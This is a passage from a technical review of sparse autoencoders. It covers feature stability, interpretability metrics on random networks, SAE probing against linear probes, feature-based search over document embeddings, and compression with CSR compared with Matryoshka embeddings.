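The theorem also requires the SAE's error to be within a constant factor of the best possible, which ordinary training can fail to achieve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on data generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and matched the SAEs' size and sparsity to the data. When some directions were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU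 and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. A dictionary of the true directions could have rebuilt the data almost perfectly, so the SAEs' error was far from the best possible. They did recover the most common directions first, as the recovery principle predicts.

To test the theory on real vectors, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in every larger SAE, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas most PCA directions had no match.

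The theory also implies that a general feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to include both it and its more specific versions. In the Gemini SAEs, the feature for text beginning with "a" returned in this way. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of matching inputs on which that feature was active.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
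|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the general one. At 131,072, the SAE had both the separate features and the general one. But Peng and colleagues also raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, and the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest. The splitting may therefore be caused more by too few active features than by dictionary size. Too few active features could also explain compounds like "Einstein", since the SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had only about 42 active per token. However, nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model.

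The results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The 4,096-feature Gemini SAE has about 3,000 persistent features, equal to only 2.3% of the number of features in the largest SAE. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of equal size, counting rare features as much as common ones. The closest equivalent in the other paper is the comparison between training collections, whose range of 26% to 59% includes both of Paulo and Belrose's figures, 30% and 42%. The recovery principle is also consistent with their finding that the shared fraction falls as SAEs get larger, as long as the number of shared features grows.

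Unlike the other study, which used token activations inside an MLP, Peng and colleagues used embeddings of whole texts. They also applied a looser matching standard, comparing only decoder directions, and their main experiments varied the size or the training data without isolating the effect of the random seed. Both studies support the view that common features recur, but it is still unknown whether rare features would also become stable in a sufficiently large SAE with enough active features.

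### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

Peng and colleagues also compared the largest SAEs for their two separately trained embedding models and found about 11,000 features that activated on similar texts in both, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These shared features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but they could still reflect patterns in the text that any network might pass along.

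Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the original token vectors, and in another they randomised those too. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions with fuzzing, the test based on marked tokens.

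The scores for the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller Pythias, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

A random network can score well because it does not destroy the structure of its input. It gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and any particular word is rare in ordinary text. If the starting vectors are sparse sums x = Dz, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

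Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse code z with different directions. An SAE can recover that code even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks preserve sparse structure, and some that they add to it, but they did not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

The features of the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. They claim only that average interpretability scores cannot show what training adds, and explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture it. agarriga, in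 *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, similarly argues that the result is more likely a fault of automated interpretation, which should improve as AI writes more specific descriptions.

A measure that doesn't use descriptions supports this reading. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the space. It compares two sets of SAEs that EleutherAI trained with the same method and data, one on SmolLM2-135M and one on a random copy of it. On the random copy, the unevenness stayed within 0.7% of its minimum, while on the trained model it was higher in all ten layers. This is evidence that SAEs pick up something the model learned, though it comes from a single pair of models.

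Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained SAEs with "soft-frozen" ones, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The two did about equally well on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language.

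The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot, though, so it is not an ordinary random baseline. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that start. Random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Freezing the decoder completely reduced performance more. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in the JumpReLU SAE, and the editing score of the BatchTopK SAE fell from roughly 0.73 to about 0.6. But even the completely frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, at 0.70, when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a given concept by chance.

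### SAEs against simpler classifiers

If the scores are unreliable, researchers can instead test whether SAEs help with a task people care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probing, which means training a small classifier to read a property from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples. The baselines, logistic regression and four other standard methods, used the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

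Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result can make SAEs look good by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task, and only then measured it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

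Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average improvement from SAE probes when the training set had as few as two examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when up to half of the labels were corrupted. SAEs might be expected to help more in these conditions, because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example by being in another language. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier.

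At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on detecting whether a user intends harm. Their data included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. They tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

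A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, so part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. Because of these findings and negative results from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

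In a published exchange about these results, Sam Marks objected that probing does not test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations might not make a classifier generalise better, because a classifier limited to a few concepts has no guaranteed advantage over one that uses everything. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE did not find the right concept. The SAE may have missed it, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but the linear probe is the better detector in either case.

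### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues, including all three researchers who proposed the atomic theory, accept the negative results but argue that their scope is limited. In probing and steering, a person names a concept in advance and then tries to detect or produce it. A labelled dataset or a plain instruction to the model is usually enough for that. An SAE is also at a disadvantage because its code cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from.

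In other tasks, the goal is to find out which concepts matter. A researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline, or what distinguishes the speeches of two parties in Congress. An SAE trained on the texts' embeddings supplies a list of candidates, such as "economic inequality" or "criticizes inaction by Congress", and the researcher can check which of them predict the outcome. A linear probe cannot supply this list, because the researcher has to choose a concept before training the probe.

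In the DeepMind project, for example, SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket, and the team removed these differences before comparing the methods. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets with simpler methods. Marks adds that ordinary semantic search did well in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden objective. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why SAEs did worse than other methods at probing. To show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, researchers would have to compare them with other methods that propose concepts.

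DeepMind's interpretability team has since made such comparisons part of its approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards safety-relevant tasks with measurable results, where simple methods sometimes beat complex ones.

### Describing activations in text, or reading the neurons

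Two alternatives from 2026 don't use a learned dictionary. One of them, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May, describes activations in text. A sentence can combine concepts, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whether Einstein should be one feature or six. The tests on random networks are just as relevant here, because a fluent description can be convincing even if it reflects nothing the model learned.

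Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that the model's own neurons are readable enough to study directly. In an essay, Cammarata attributes polysemantic neurons to faults in early image models and reports retraining one such model, InceptionV1, with newer architectural features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons became more general, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated concepts, which superposition predicts they would.

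In language models, Cammarata finds that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, and roughly estimates that 90% of these have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

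In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. So the model relies mostly on a small share of its neurons at any moment, much as an SAE represents each activation with a few active features. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, from which a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage. The language model also simulated each neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

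The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate the neuron with random text, so an overly broad description could still score well. The simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting the neuron's activation on individual tokens.

Four days later, testingthewaters (2026) responded in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by asking which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers most need explanations when a model does something unexpected, and neurons that are easy to describe on familiar text may behave differently on unusual text. The response proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, but offers no evidence that the descriptions would fail there.

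Goodfire's argument applies to the neurons inside an MLP, not to the coordinates of an embedding, which have no individual role. Even if every neuron in a model were interpretable, someone who wanted to interpret its embeddings would still need to find suitable directions.

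## Reading and steering search through document embeddings

An SAE trained on document embeddings can divide the similarity between a query and a document among features with readable descriptions. It also lets users weaken or strengthen one feature of a query and run the search again.

### One vector per document

Training data are much scarcer when each document has only one vector. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations. MS MARCO, a collection of web passages for testing search, provides 8.8 million passage embeddings, and the abstracts of one scientific field provide a few hundred thousand. Researchers therefore train on the same vectors many times, 128 in one case.

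Each vector also combines more information. An abstract's embedding reflects the paper's subject, its methods and the kind of claim it makes, and pooling leaves no record of what each word contributed. Each feature has one value for the whole document, so its description has to predict which documents activate it, but not which tokens.

Accurate reconstruction is also not enough, because search depends on small differences in similarity. In an example from *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026), the five best results have cosines between 0.8436 and 0.8483. An error of 0.005 in the fifth result's cosine could move it to first place.

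Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured this effect with an SAE trained only to reconstruct MS MARCO embeddings. With 32 active features and a normalised error of 0.19, the rebuilt embeddings still placed 96.4% of the relevant passages in the top thousand, compared with 98.6% for the originals, but ranked them less accurately. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1/rank of the first relevant result over all queries, fell from 0.411 to 0.328.

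### Features from scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to apply SAEs to text embeddings, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They embedded 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts with an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text, and trained separate TopK SAEs for the two fields. They concentrated on three sizes: 3,072 features with 16 active, 6,144 with 32 active, and 9,216 with 64 active. On computer science, the normalised errors were 0.23, 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. No features were dead at the end of training.

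GPT-4o labelled each feature from the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. It listed what the first group had in common, removed anything that also appeared in the second, and summarised the rest in at most eight words. GPT-4o-mini then read six new abstracts one at a time, three that activated the feature and three that did not, and gave a confidence between −1 and 1 that the feature was active for each. The readability score is the correlation between these confidences and the true answers.

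The median score was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE. Some features correspond to a subject, such as the cosmic microwave background, and others to a kind of paper. One of the latter responds to critiques and refutations of theories, whether they concern string theory, star clusters or dark matter.

These scores are probably too high, because the inactive abstracts were chosen at random. As in the tests on tokens, an overly broad label, such as "black holes" for a feature that responds only to one effect near them, would usually pass.

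A label can also be accurate within one field without capturing everything a direction represents. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astronomy and computer science SAEs and found a few pairs of features with nearly identical directions but unrelated meanings. One pair was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Each label fits its own collection, but the shared direction may reflect similar wording more than either subject.

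Park and colleagues tested their descriptions with human annotators, who saw the descriptions and strengths of a passage's active features and had to pick that passage out of ten. The annotators were right 94.3% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. In another test, annotators predicted which of two passages the embedding model would rank higher for a query, with an accuracy above 90%. They could also read the passages, and the study had no comparison group without descriptions, so it is unclear how much the features helped.

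### Editing a query

O'Neill and colleagues built a web tool that shows a query's active features as sliders. For the query "measurable signatures of stochasticity in star formation in galaxies", the features include star formation, at 0.68, and stochastic processes in astrophysics, at 0.67. A user who wants papers on star formation without the emphasis on randomness could edit the query as follows:

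1. Embed the query and run the SAE's encoder to get its code.
2. Change the value for stochastic processes from 0.67 to 0.
3. Run the decoder on the edited code to get a new query embedding.
4. Rank the documents by their cosine with this new embedding.

The decoder adds up feature directions, so the edit has a simple effect. If x̂ is the rebuilt query, f the feature's direction and δ the change in its value, the new query is

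x̂′ = x̂ + δf,

and its dot product with a document d changes by δ(f·d). Documents that point strongly along f are affected most.

Suppose paper A has a dot product of 0.6 with the star formation direction and 0.1 with the stochastic one, and paper B has the reverse. Counting only these two features, A scores 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.475 and B scores 0.470, so they are almost tied. After the edit, A scores 0.408 and B scores 0.068. The cosine also divides by the length of the new query, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the length is the same for every document.

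The sliders can also show when a query activates irrelevant features. This query activates features labelled "Signature change in cosmology" and "Measure problem in cosmology", apparently because it contains the words "signatures" and "measurable". The user can turn these features off.

To test such edits, O'Neill and colleagues took 50 research queries in each field. They set one random active feature to 0 and gave an unrelated inactive one a random value of up to 5. A language model then compared the top ten papers from before and after the edit and had to identify the changed features from five options. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to make the same change. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the edited and original queries, accuracy was about 20% higher for SAE edits than for rewording.

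This shows that people can shift the results in a chosen direction while keeping much of the original query. Nobody judged the relevance of the new results, so the test doesn't show whether they are more useful. It also used only features whose labels had scored above 0.9.

Strong edits have side effects because feature directions overlap, so re-encoding the edited vector can give a different code from the one the user asked for. O'Neill and colleagues tried to correct this by searching for a code that becomes the intended one after it is decoded and re-encoded. The search got closer to the intended code when they turned a feature on, but not when they turned one off.

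Shin and Kim give further examples with embeddings of Wikipedia sentences. For the query "The record for the longest jump was broken during the Olympic trials", they set a feature for jumping to 0. Four of the new top five results were about records in other events, but the one ranked fourth was still about the long jumper Mike Powell. These are selected cases, and Shin and Kim do not report how often such edits succeed.

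### Checking that a feature affects the score

A feature that is active in both a query and a document may contribute little to their similarity. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the part of the document's original embedding that lies along the shared features' directions, then comparing it with the query again. This lowered the average similarity on all seven test collections. Removing features that were active only in the document raised it. The shared features therefore account for some of the similarity score.

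They also address a problem with having one vector per document. A text may be relevant because of its purpose or the question it answers, even if it states neither, and an SAE may not learn a readable feature for something so implicit. For each training document, they have a language model write a summary, a statement of what the text is useful for, and some questions with answers. They train a small network to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding, so the texts don't have to be generated for new documents. They train the SAE on the embeddings of both the original and the generated texts.

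In one example, the query asks about Marx's account of profit and the document discusses surplus value. An ordinary SAE finds only vague connections, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". The new method finds features for capitalist employment, surplus value and the distribution of income, although the last two are active only in the predicted versions of the document. A language model was generally better at telling which texts activate a feature when it used the new method's feature descriptions than when it used those from an ordinary or untrained SAE. This gain in readability came from different training data, since the loss still measures only reconstruction.

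### Adding a loss for retrieval

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, changed the loss instead. They trained TopK SAEs on MS MARCO embeddings from BGE, an open embedding model. They argue that squared error treats each vector separately, so it doesn't account for the relationship between queries and documents. If a query has dot products of 0.80 and 0.75 with two documents, a reconstruction that lowers both by 0.1 preserves their ranking, but one that lowers only the first by that amount reverses it.

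For each training query, they therefore choose 16 relevant documents and convert their scores s(q, d) into probabilities:

P(q, d) = exp(s(q, d)) / Σ exp(s(q, d′)), summed over the 16 documents d′.

They do the same with the rebuilt vectors to get P̂, and add this KL divergence to the squared error:

Σ P(q, d) log [P(q, d) / P̂(q, d)].

Subtracting 0.1 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this term penalises only changes in the differences between scores. Its target is the embedding model's own scoring, so unlike InfoNCE, it isn't designed to improve on that model.

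They then searched by comparing either the rebuilt embeddings or the sparse codes themselves. The table gives the MRR on MS MARCO, with the share of the original in brackets.

| Active features | Sparse codes | Rebuilt embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.272 (75%) | 0.298 (83%) |
| 64 | 0.306 (85%) | 0.319 (89%) |
| 128 | 0.331 (92%) | 0.346 (96%) |
| Original embeddings | | 0.361 |

When trained with squared error alone, the sparse codes with 128 active features reached only 0.276, so the retrieval loss recovered well over half of the gap to the original. On collections from the BEIR benchmark, the codes with 128 active features kept 81% of the original MRR and the rebuilt embeddings kept 92%.

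Comparing codes ignores similarities between features, which is probably one reason the codes are less accurate. If a query activates a feature for salaries and a document activates one for hourly wages, their codes share no active features. The decoder directions of the two features may still have a cosine of 0.6, which makes the rebuilt embeddings similar.

Kang and colleagues also report that strengthening relevant features improves search. When they edited documents, the MRR rose to a perfect 1.0. But they used the known correct answers to decide which documents to edit, so this result doesn't show that a user could find the right feature. In their more realistic example, the query is about the primary focus of a university education. Strengthening a feature for employment raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three, and strengthening one for learning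 raised the number on learning from three to five.

### Whether a retrieval loss makes features harder to read

A retrieval loss trains an SAE to learn features that distinguish relevant documents from others, whether or not people can name what those features represent. None of the studies here trains two SAEs that differ only in this loss and scores the features of both for readability, so they don't isolate the loss's effect on readability.

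Kang and colleagues did not score their features for readability. They described features by finding token patterns with Neuron to Graph and having GPT-4o-mini summarise them. Some of the descriptions are clear, but the main features for a passage on divorce lawyers' fees include one described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which mixes two meanings of "court". Another is described as "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to refer to the method rather than any text. The problem could be in the descriptions or in the features themselves. Without a similar list for an SAE trained on squared error alone, it can't be attributed to the retrieval loss.

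In *Explanations that Transfer*, a study of medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) report the most thorough measurements. They trained TopK SAEs on CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical passages with 2,000 questions, 1,400 of which they used for training. They added an InfoNCE loss on the sparse codes with CURE's relevance labels as the target, so the codes can outperform the original embeddings. The table gives nDCG@10 in percent for BGE embeddings with 64 active features.

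| Test collection | Original embeddings | Codes, squared error only | Codes, with InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, new questions | 53.1 | 47.8 | 57.1 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 33.0 | 31.9 |

Training with InfoNCE helped greatly on CURE, the collection used for training, but not on the other two collections, where both kinds of code did worse than the original embeddings. It mainly fitted the SAE to CURE's definition of relevance.

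Bouchacourt and Brison tested readability by having a small medical language model describe each feature of the SAE trained with InfoNCE and then predict which texts would activate it. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on five collections that the SAE had not trained on. The same test gave 0.21 for the coordinates of the original embeddings and 0.32 for a network with the same loss but no sparsity or enlarged dictionary. Features trained with a retrieval loss can therefore be much more readable than raw coordinates. But Bouchacourt and Brison compared the SAEs with and without InfoNCE only on search accuracy, so their results don't show whether adding InfoNCE makes features less readable.

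The correlation of 0.44 is lower than O'Neill and colleagues' scores, but this isn't evidence of such a drawback because the studies used different texts and different models to make the predictions. On CURE, changing only the model that made the predictions moved the correlation between 0.36 and 0.48. On a sample of 30 features, the averaged predictions of five medical experts had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations and were right in 27 of 30 cases. However, the sample came from the 60 features with the highest scores, so it shows only how readable the best features are.

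The features were clear enough to help diagnose a failed search. For a question about how to monitor newborns who take retinoids, a group of drugs, the SAE ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The acne passage scored higher on the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance because it uses those words repeatedly. Only the infant health feature was higher for the right passage, and its effect was too weak to offset the other three.

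Shin and Kim used no retrieval loss, so their study can serve only as a reference point. They trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active, on 3.8 million sentence embeddings from the E5 model, and it explained 92.6% of the variance. One feature responds to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax. GPT-4o-mini found coherent labels for most of the features they gave it, but they did not test whether the labels predict activations. To measure how distinct the features are, they averaged the absolute cosine between feature directions and got 0.041. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so a dictionary of meaningless directions would score better.

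Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs come closer to the missing comparison, although they use token activations and not document embeddings. Their extra loss term protects linear predictions that depend on the activations only through the dot products between them, so it also encourages the SAE to preserve the similarities that search relies on. In the Pythia pair, the term brought no gain for predictors limited to a few features. The probability that a five-feature classifier ranks a text with the concept above one without it was 0.004 lower with the term, averaged over 60 groups of concepts, so preserving similarities did little harm to these classifiers. This result comes from a single pair of SAEs, and Deshpande did not have anyone describe the features or score descriptions of them.

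There is better evidence that features become less readable when more of them are active. Park and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, and asked it to find the intruder. Its accuracy was 85.9% for the SAE with 32 active features and 76.4% for the one with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. The MRR of the rebuilt embeddings rose from 0.328 with 32 active features to 0.371 with 128. O'Neill and colleagues also found that labels predicted activations less well when more features were active. Engineers who want more accurate search from an SAE may therefore have to accept less readable features, even if they train it without a retrieval loss.

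## Compressing embeddings into sparse codes

An SAE can also help the many engineers who don't need readable features but want embeddings that take up less memory and still rank documents correctly.

Sparse codes save space because only their non-zero entries need to be stored. *The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) compresses text embeddings of 768 numbers, which take 3,072 bytes each at four bytes per number. Its SAE has 4,096 features, 32 of them active. Storing the position and value of each active feature takes 8 bytes, so each code takes 32 × 8 = 256 bytes, a twelfth of the original size.

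The same 256 bytes could hold a dense embedding of 64 numbers, so the SAE is worth using only if its code preserves more information than a good embedding of that size. A 64-number embedding represents every document with the same 64 directions, while the SAE represents each document with its own set of 32 directions out of 4,096, which allows about 10⁸⁰ combinations. The code for a document about tax law therefore doesn't need to include directions that matter only for recipes. However, the SAE code uses half its space to record which directions it includes.

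### Matryoshka embeddings

The main rival is the Matryoshka embedding, a dense vector whose first m numbers also work as a shorter embedding. To shorten one, an engineer keeps the first m numbers and rescales the result to length 1. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, introduced the method with image classifiers. For an image x with label y, let F(x)₁:ₘ be the first m numbers of the network's embedding and W⁽ᵐ⁾ a linear classifier for that length. The loss is

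L = Σₘ cₘ · CE(W⁽ᵐ⁾F(x)₁:ₘ, y), summed over the chosen lengths m,

where CE is the cross-entropy of the classifier's prediction and the weights cₘ are usually all 1. For ResNet-50, an image network whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers, they used nine lengths: 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 2,048. The first 8 numbers contribute to all nine terms and the last 1,024 to only one, so training moves the most useful information to the front. Text search needs a different loss at each length. LinkedIn's engineers, for example, average InfoNCE over the lengths, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025).

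On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the shortened embeddings were at least as accurate as embeddings from separate networks trained for each length. Text embeddings can also be shortened substantially with little loss in retrieval quality. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), the first 256 of 768 numbers kept 99.9% of the full embedding's nDCG@10, the first 64 kept 93.5% and the first 32 kept 83.9%. OpenAI and Google support Matryoshka embeddings in their commercial services. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 embedding models, which led their size classes on a public leaderboard in July 2025, also support them.

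Matryoshka training changes the network itself, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for anyone without its weights. The owner then has to embed every document again. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes full retraining as a requirement, but Kusupati and colleagues' own tests support a weaker claim. In those tests, they retrained different parts of an ordinary trained ResNet-50 and measured classification accuracy at each embedding length.

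| Retrained part | First 8 numbers | First 64 | All 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 5.15% | 52.66% | 69.72% |
| Last block and classifiers | 60.02% | 74.29% | 75.97% |
| Whole network, from the start | 66.63% | 75.82% | 76.80% |

Retraining the classifiers alone fails because it leaves the embedding unchanged, and the first 8 numbers of an ordinary embedding are arbitrary. Wen and colleagues got 4.56% accuracy with 8 numbers chosen at random. Retraining one block recovers most of the accuracy.

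Other methods leave the network unchanged. *Matryoshka-Adaptor* (2024) tunes existing embeddings for shorter lengths without access to the model's parameters. Simply truncating the embeddings works well for some models but not others. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), gte-Qwen2 embeddings lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval when cut to 512 numbers, about 14% of their length. E5-large embeddings lost about 13 points when cut to 128 of their 1,024 numbers.

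Wen and colleagues also write that Matryoshka training lowers ImageNet accuracy by 5% at full length, but their own results for the same ResNet-50 show a much smaller drop, from 76.87% to 76.80%. The drop was larger for ALIGN, a model that matches images with text. Kusupati and colleagues report that ALIGN, which was not trained on ImageNet, reached 62.26% accuracy on it with Matryoshka training and 66.39% with standard training.

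### How CSR trains its codes

Wen and colleagues proposed Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR) as an alternative that keeps the embedding model frozen. It uses the TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues, with an added encoder bias and a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The database stores the code z. The dictionary size h is 4d, four times the length of the embedding. NV-Embed-V2, the text model in their main experiments, produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so its SAE has 16,384 features. Wen and colleagues chose 4d after trying sizes from d to 16d on ImageNet embeddings from two networks. Accuracy peaked at 4d and fell with larger dictionaries, especially when few features were active, probably because much of the dictionary went unused.

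The loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8 + βL_aux + γL_con.

The first three terms come from Gao and colleagues: squared error at two values of k, which makes the code usable at several lengths, and the auxiliary loss against dead features. The last term is a contrastive loss on the codes. For a batch of B items, Wen and colleagues print it as

L_con = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ·zᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ)) ], with j running over the other items.

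This loss has the form of InfoNCE, but it treats each item as its own match, so zᵢ·zᵢ is just the squared length of the item's code. In text search, the match for a query is normally a passage that answers it. No term in this loss raises the similarity between a query and its answer, and if both are in the same batch, the loss pushes their codes apart.

The loss is lower when the codes in a batch overlap less. For a batch of two items, each with two active features of value 1, it is 0.69 if they share both features, 0.31 if they share one and 0.13 if they share none. A feature with the same value in every code adds equally to all the dot products and cancels out, so it takes up one of the k places without lowering the loss. The loss therefore spreads the items across more of the dictionary. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that, when k was 8, 16 or 32, adding the loss to Gao and colleagues'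 remedies left fewer dead features than the remedies alone.

Scaling up the codes also lowers the loss. In the case with one shared feature, doubling every value reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.02. The reconstruction terms discourage this scaling, because the reconstruction would overshoot the embedding unless the decoder directions shrank to match.

The experiments did not always follow the printed formula. For text classification and clustering, Wen and colleagues treated items with the same label as matches, so CSR learned from labels that a plain SAE does not use. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with CSR, reprints the formula with each item as its own match, but also describes CSR's matches as altered copies of an item, such as crops of the same image. For retrieval, Wen and colleagues give only the formula. If they used it as printed,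 any gain over a plain SAE came from spreading out the codes, without any information about which passages answer which questions.

### What 32 active features preserve

The clearest test of CSR compares it with the full NV-Embed-V2 embedding and with a plain SAE trained on the same embeddings. The CSR and SAE codes each have 32 active features. The table shows results for five of the nine datasets, using accuracy for classification and clustering and nDCG@10, in percent, for retrieval.

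| Dataset | Task | Full embedding | Plain SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types | 92.20 | 88.11 | 91.02 |
| TwentyNewsgroups | Clustering articles by newsgroup | 64.82 | 58.63 | 63.05 |
| FiQA | Retrieval, finance | 62.65 | 49.18 | 57.54 |
| NFCorpus | Retrieval, medicine | 43.97 | 35.14 | 38.06 |
| SciFact | Retrieval, scientific claims | 77.93 | 66.04 | 71.17 |

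Embeddings compressed with a plain SAE are already usable for classification and clustering. Averaged over three datasets per task, the SAE lost 4.9 points on classification and 3.2 on clustering, but 11.4 on retrieval. CSR cut these losses to 2.0, 0.8 and 5.9 points. Retrieval loses the most, probably because it ranks individual passages by small differences in similarity, while a classifier for Banking77 only has to distinguish 77 classes.

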